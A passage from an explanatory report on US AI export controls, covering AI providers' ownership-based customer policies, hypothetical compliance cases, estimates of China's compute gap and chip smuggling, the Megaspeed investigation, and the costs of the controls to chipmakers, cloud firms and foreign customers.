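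These sales mostly support Chinese companies' business abroad. They are also one reason Microsoft stayed in China after considering leaving in 2023, according to *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies use this access for distillation. Microsoft says it monitors for misuse automatically, and the sales have continued despite the complaints. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) describes advanced talks in November over about $500 million of additional spending, and says the talks angered OpenAI. It does not accuse ByteDance itself of distilling the models.

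### Refusing customers because of their owners

A list of supported countries does not stop a Chinese company from opening an account through a subsidiary elsewhere. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in Singapore to get American technology.

Anthropic closed this route in September 2025. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars companies whose owners place them under an unsupported region's control, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions. RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* called the policy an industry first. An executive expected it to cost Anthropic revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars," according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies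 Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

No US law required this. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or work with intelligence services, and that a subsidiary abroad cannot easily resist. It also feared that such customers would use its models to develop their own.

Anthropic's rule is broader than BIS's headquarters test. Its wording suggests that it adds separate Chinese stakes together, which the headquarters test does not appear to do. The rule also isn't limited to technology companies or to owners from mainland China, so a London hotel owned by a Hong Kong company could not use Claude, even though the hotel is very unlikely to help a foreign military.

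OpenAI and Google consider where a customer is located. Both confirmed that they serve the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times investigation. OpenAI said it accepts some Chinese-owned companies where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the newspaper.

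OpenAI's approach lets harmless customers keep their access but depends on catching the harmful ones. In June 2026 it cut off API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and it informed the US government, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). OpenAI can cite this as evidence that its monitoring works, though Anthropic can argue that Alibaba should not have had access in the first place.

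But Anthropic's rule did not keep Alibaba out either, judging by the distillation campaign that Anthropic attributes to it. An ownership rule mainly excludes companies that identify themselves honestly, though it also gives Anthropic grounds to close other companies' accounts once it finds them. InternetUA reports that Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty and had begun closing workarounds in early July.

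Both companies also restrict resellers. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to resell its services without its approval. Since November 20, 2026, OpenAI has required any intermediary to get its approval before giving other people direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access*. An app that only uses a model for its own features does not need this approval.

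### Four customers compared

Suppose four customers approach an American AI provider with an Irish subsidiary. Neither the customers nor their owners are on the Entity List or a sanctions list, and all four plan ordinary civilian uses. The first three want API access, and the fourth, a Brazilian data center, wants to run the provider's model on its own chips.

| Test | German manufacturer | Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company | Student in Tehran | Brazilian data center |
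|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an item leave the provider? | No | No | No | Yes, the weights |
| Do the chip rules matter? | No | Possibly, if the model runs abroad | No | Yes |
| Is the customer listed or blocked? | No | No | No | No |
| Is the use forbidden? | No | No | No | No |
| Do sanctions cover the place? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Does EU law bind the seller? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does the provider's policy allow it? | Yes | Depends on the provider | No | Only under a special agreement |

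### The German manufacturer

A provider does not need a license to sell API access to a machine tool maker in Stuttgart. Whether it can make the sale depends on the US and EU sanctions lists, so it has to screen the company and its owners against them before opening the account.

Other parts of the manufacturer's group may be harder to serve. If the manufacturer wants to extend the service to its Moscow subsidiary, the Irish seller needs authorization from a national authority. No such law stops engineers at its Shanghai plant from using the model, but Anthropic's terms would, because they apply the supported regions policy to a customer's users as well as the customer.

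The manufacturer also has to check what it uploads. According to Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, a "global endpoint" sends each request to a region with spare capacity, while a regional endpoint keeps storage and processing in one region. Anthropic offers regions in Europe and India, among other places. If an engineer uploads export-controlled drawings through a global endpoint and the request goes to India, the manufacturer has exported technology there, and the EU's standing permission EU001 does not cover India. A European endpoint avoids that transfer. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for complying with this rule, since it knows which of its drawings are controlled.

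### The Singapore subsidiary

The provider's ownership policy decides this case. Anthropic's rules require it to refuse the subsidiary, while OpenAI and Google may accept it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, calls such sales "entirely legal," even though the three parent companies are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

A provider that accepts the subsidiary should still identify its ultimate parent, screen the whole ownership chain, and watch for distillation and military use. It should also check where the model runs, because section 744.24, BIS's rule on rented computing power, might apply if the chips are in Singapore.

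That uncertainty could matter a lot to a provider with a very large customer. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, renting the 758 chips needed to exceed BIS's threshold costs about $20 million a year (758 × $3 × 8,760 hours). ByteDance's reported spending with Microsoft is more than 50 times that. This spending includes other cloud services, and an API's price covers more than chips, but the gap is wide enough that ByteDance could well be above the threshold. A provider with such a customer should ask BIS for a written answer before the February 17, 2027 deadline for existing operators.

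By contrast, a supplier would need a license to send the same subsidiary a single H200. The Financial Times investigation added to a debate over whether the United States should restrict models as it does chips.

### The student in Tehran

OFAC's Iran regulations decide this case. The provider must refuse general API access, because the general license for communications probably does not cover it.

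The general license permits some services but does not require anyone to offer them. A provider could build a translation product for Iran, limit it to what the license covers, and keep records of its reasoning. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic leave Iran off their lists of supported countries, so in practice they have to screen for users there.

The provider should not refuse people just because they are Iranian. If the student moves to Toronto and settles there, the ban on services to Iran no longer prevents the provider from serving them. Location checks can still cause problems after a visit home. OpenAI warns that a device used in an unsupported region may keep showing an error after its owner returns to a supported country, and advises clearing browser cookies.

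### The Brazilian data center

Under the five-country license requirement of November 2026, a supplier needs a US license to fill a Brazilian company's order for B200s, because Brazil is on the list and the buyer is not American. The model's developer does not apply for that license, but the company cannot run the model without the chips. If the company already has suitable chips in its data center, it would not normally need a new license to run another model on them.

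The weights are easier to export than the chips. Since BIS deleted ECCN 4E091, the developer can generally send unpublished weights to São Paulo without a license. It should check who owns the data center, who will use the model and whether any of them are military or weapons users. It also needs a contract that forbids passing the weights on.

For commercial reasons, most developers of leading closed models would refuse to hand over their weights. Anthropic's standard terms let customers use its services but not duplicate them, so a Brazilian company would need a separate agreement to hold the weights. An open-weight American model avoids this problem, but the chips still need a license.

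If the data center later offers computing power to Chinese companies, section 744.24 could require another license. The Brazilian company could resell API access instead of buying controlled chips, but OpenAI or Anthropic would have to approve it as an intermediary. The company could also rent servers in Brazil from an American cloud company, whose suppliers can use the exclusion for US-headquartered buyers if they file the required reports.

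## What the controls have achieved and what they cost

US export controls now mainly target computing power, and Chinese companies have much less of it than American ones. It is harder to say how much of that gap the controls caused, how many chips still reach China, and what the restrictions cost.

### The gap in computing power

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Their estimate took three steps:

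1. **Power.** They measured the cooling equipment visible in satellite photos, because cooling has to match the heat that computers give off. Four buildings with dense cooling could support 286 megawatts of computing equipment, and three of them were running.
2. **Chips.** They estimated which chips Huawei had sold about four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs.
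3. **Conversion.** A 910C performs about 76 percent as well as an H100, so the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s.

That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the world's largest. The estimate's margin of error runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Horinger is still among China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it.

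National totals are less certain. The New York Times, quoted in the newsletter post *Weekly*, put Chinese companies' computing power at the equivalent of about 1.16 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 two years earlier. The Colossus 2 data center alone now has about 1.1 million.

Electricity does not explain the difference in computing power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States, which is less than three times as much. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Nvidia's total output of computing power at about 25 times Huawei's.

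Huawei's main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's longer report on Huawei's plans projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in 10 times its domestic supply, it would have as much memory as Nvidia but only a ninth of the computing power.

Chinese chipmakers might have lagged without any controls, but Chinese AI companies could then have bought Nvidia's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so three million of them would provide more than two and a half times the computing power Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. According to the Institute for Progress, another think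 tank, Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026. The controls therefore probably account for much of the gap, if most restricted chips stay out of China.

### The gap between models

The difference between the two countries' models is much smaller. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by 7 months on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

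Other measures suggest the gap is very small. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 6 percent in June, compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 percent by October.

These numbers are compatible. If the best American model scores 80 on a test and the best Chinese one scores 77.6, the gap is 3 percent, but an American model may have passed 77.6 seven months earlier. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

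Chinese developers have few chips but are only months behind their American rivals, because they train efficiently and have also used smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models. The model gap therefore shows what happened under controls that developers could get around, and is weak evidence of what tight controls would do.

In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) writes that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026) describes the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine as Washington and the AI companies close all three routes at once. These are forecasts, and a nine-month gap is well within the range that Epoch AI has already observed. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), a group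 of senators cited a current gap of six to nine months in a letter of November 12, a week before the rental rule took effect.

### DeepSeek and the move to Huawei chips

Critics argue that the controls push China to replace American chips with its own. DeepSeek is the best-known example. In 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reported that DeepSeek ran mostly on Western hardware and had lost time trying to train on Huawei chips. In December 2026, DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

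DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Huawei has advertised this chip as about half as fast as an H100, so the order would provide the computing power of roughly 80,000 H100s, about as much as Horinger has now.

Switching to new chips is easier for running models than for training them, but training is moving too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

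Selling China more American chips does not appear to stop its push for its own. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the decision to allow some sales has not changed that push. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even where licenses exist. EconoTimes has reported US approvals for more than 879,000 AI chips for China, but these approvals help Nvidia keep the Chinese market only if buyers there purchase the chips.

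Chinese chips have also been slow to replace Western ones. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as poorly documented and full of bugs, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because Chinese demand exceeds its supply (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

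The controls have probably sped up substitution, because they gave companies like DeepSeek a reason to do the tedious work of adapting their software. Relaxing the US rules would not undo that work, so substitution is a better argument against having imposed the controls than for lifting them now.

### How SemiAnalysis counts smuggled chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China (Patel, Doug and colleagues, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, November 12, 2026). The estimate comes from a private model that tracks where AI chips are made and where they go, and it excludes weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US rules.

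On December 4, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gave some public evidence. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. The two countries count differently. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records a sale to Malaysia, while China records a server made in Taiwan.

This alone does not show smuggling, because the same customs code covers ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. SemiAnalysis therefore looked at prices and found that servers on the Indonesian and Malaysian routes cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than an ordinary server. It puts the value of the suspicious trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more.

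$11 billion buys 27,500 servers at $400,000 each, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. Those chips would use very roughly 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The public statistics therefore support about a quarter of the 1.5 gigawatts, though they cover only one year. The rest depends on a model that outsiders can't check without subscribing. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is chips reexported from the United States.

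Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming one kilowatt per chip. An H100 with its share of the server uses closer to 1.3 kilowatts, which gives about 1.15 million chips. That is almost exactly the New York Times figure for all the computing power Chinese companies had at the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, either a large number of restricted chips arrived in 2026 or the usual estimates of Chinese computing power are much too low.

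Large-scale smuggling is plausible even if the exact figure is not. The US Department of Justice said in a joint statement with the Commerce Department (2026) that prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. These charges do not prove that the smuggling occurred, and they cover only the cases that investigators found.

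### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest publicly known case. In *Nvidia*, Dubitsky (2026), a harsh critic of the chipmaker, cites customs records analyzed by Bloomberg. The records show at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, about 136,000 chips, going to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. If each chip is at least as fast as an H100, together they have more than 1.6 times Horinger's computing power.

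The US government has published a timeline:

- **2024.** The Commerce Department noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation.
- **May 2025.** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- **June 2025.** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

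The Commerce Department paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026), which reported no known charges against Nvidia or Megaspeed as of November 11. Singapore's police found no offense but warned Huang and barred her from returning, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). House Democrats have asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry.

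The customs records show that the chips reached Malaysia, but not that they went on to China. If they stayed in Malaysia and Chinese companies rented them, the legal question is whether such rentals broke US law, which was disputed before November 2026.

The case also shows how slow enforcement is. Two years after the investigation began, the government had not brought charges, and an AI chip can lose much of its value in that time. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) adds that BIS has not published country-by-country evidence for its new license requirements for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Better enforcement of the old rules might have achieved as much as the new requirements.

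Supporters can answer that even leaky controls make chips scarce and expensive. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. Buyers would not pay that if they could easily get chips another way.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent

There is no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers know fairly well how many chips China makes and buys, but cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. Any comparison of how many chips the US and China have therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use.

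Patel and colleagues argue that renting was better for the United States than the alternatives because American companies kept the profits, and the government could watch what Chinese laboratories were doing and cut them off almost instantly. They also think rentals slightly weakened China's motive to use its own chips.

The first and last points are sound, but the other two are weaker. The government can monitor only what the cloud operator sees, which is often little. Cutting off a customer does not take away a model it has already trained, because the customer can download the weights in a day. The power to cut off access matters more when a company uses rented chips to serve its users every day.

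### What the controls cost chip sellers and cloud companies

Nvidia's accounts give the firmest figures. When the US government stopped its H20 sales to China in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*. In the next quarter, its H20 sales fell by $4 billion and it sold none in China, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports. The two figures can't be added, because the charge mostly reflects chips and parts Nvidia could no longer use, while the $4 billion is lost revenue.

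The loss hurt Nvidia, but its revenue from data center computing was still $33.8 billion that quarter, 50 percent more than a year earlier. It also sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China. When factories cannot make enough chips to meet demand, Nvidia can replace sales lost in China with sales elsewhere. The Institute for Progress calculates that for each H200 made for China, Nvidia could instead make B200s with a combined 1.7 times the processing performance.

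The November rule shifted much of the cost to cloud companies. Even before the rule, Nvidia had told its partners abroad to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue from non-Chinese customers. One provider predicted that this would "definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). After the rule came out, some sellers reportedly refused to supply cloud companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, citing CNBC). BIS allows up to 757 H100s without a license, so these sellers are being much stricter than the law requires.

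AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary, attributes to SemiAnalysis's December 4 article a total of $12.58 billion in cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule. It does not explain how SemiAnalysis arrived at the total, which is hard to interpret because it combines delays with cancellations. A canceled five-year contract is a larger loss than a shipment that arrives two months late, and BIS intended contracts with Chinese tenants to be canceled.

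Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the South Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia asked the companies that build its AI servers to stop shipping them to four Southeast Asian countries. They also write that Dell and Supermicro have reportedly warned buyers in the region not to expect servers they had already ordered. Operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly looking for buyers for their chips, and banks have frozen some project loans. A Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers can therefore lose business too.

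### What the June shutdown cost foreign customers

When Anthropic turned off two models for 18 days in June 2026, customers abroad lost a service they had paid for, without warning and through no fault of their own. A software company in Munich that had built a product on Fable 5 had to switch to another model or stop selling the product. Because the order behind the shutdown targeted only foreigners, customers abroad have more reason than Americans to fear another one.

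The shutdown's lasting damage to trust is harder to establish, because it is unclear how many European companies or governments changed their plans in response. The EU's objection in late November to American pressure over chip sales to China shows friction over the reach of US law, but it does not show that European customers are abandoning American models.

The government restored access quickly, as supporters of the order can point out, but Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the restrictions. Other signals since then have not been reassuring. On November 20, President Trump said, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries," and promised unspecified "tremendous penalties," according to EconoTimes.

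A European company can protect itself by keeping a second provider ready or running an open-weight model on its own servers, but neither makes it fully independent. A French developer's models, for example, probably still run on Nvidia chips, which remain subject to US law.

### Why companies use Chinese open models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call the practice a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

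The American companies in the chairs' report chose Chinese models because these are cheap, easy to customize and good. They also give up little in quality. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The companies could buy American models throughout the year except during the June shutdown, so the report does not support the claim, sometimes made by critics of export controls, that limits on American models drive customers to Chinese ones.

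The same reasons would attract a company in Jakarta or Warsaw, with or without access limits. To show that the limits cause adoption, researchers would have to compare countries that lost access to American models with similar countries that kept it. The June shutdown is a poor test because it affected every country at once and lasted less than three weeks. It is plausible that the limits cause adoption among customers who can't buy American models at all, but nobody appears to have shown this for customers who merely worry about losing access.

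### What the time gained is worth

Supporters mainly argue that the controls buy time. If an American model learns to find software flaws seven months before a Chinese one does, American companies have seven months to fix them. This benefit depends on somebody using the time, and it shrinks if Chinese developers catch up faster, as they did when the gap fell to four months. Supporters can reply that the gap would have been even smaller if Chinese companies could have bought all the chips they wanted.

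They also argue that the controls keep computing power from the Chinese military. This is difficult to verify because military programs are secret, and whether it is true depends on what the military wants to do. Anyone can download Kimi K3, whose 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits each. That fits in the memory of a single server with eight B300s, and no export control will keep one server out of China.

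But a military that wants to analyze every satellite image it receives, or train its own large models, needs thousands of chips and has to compete for them with companies like DeepSeek. At that scale, scarcity can force the Chinese government to choose between military and commercial projects, even if smugglers bring in some chips.
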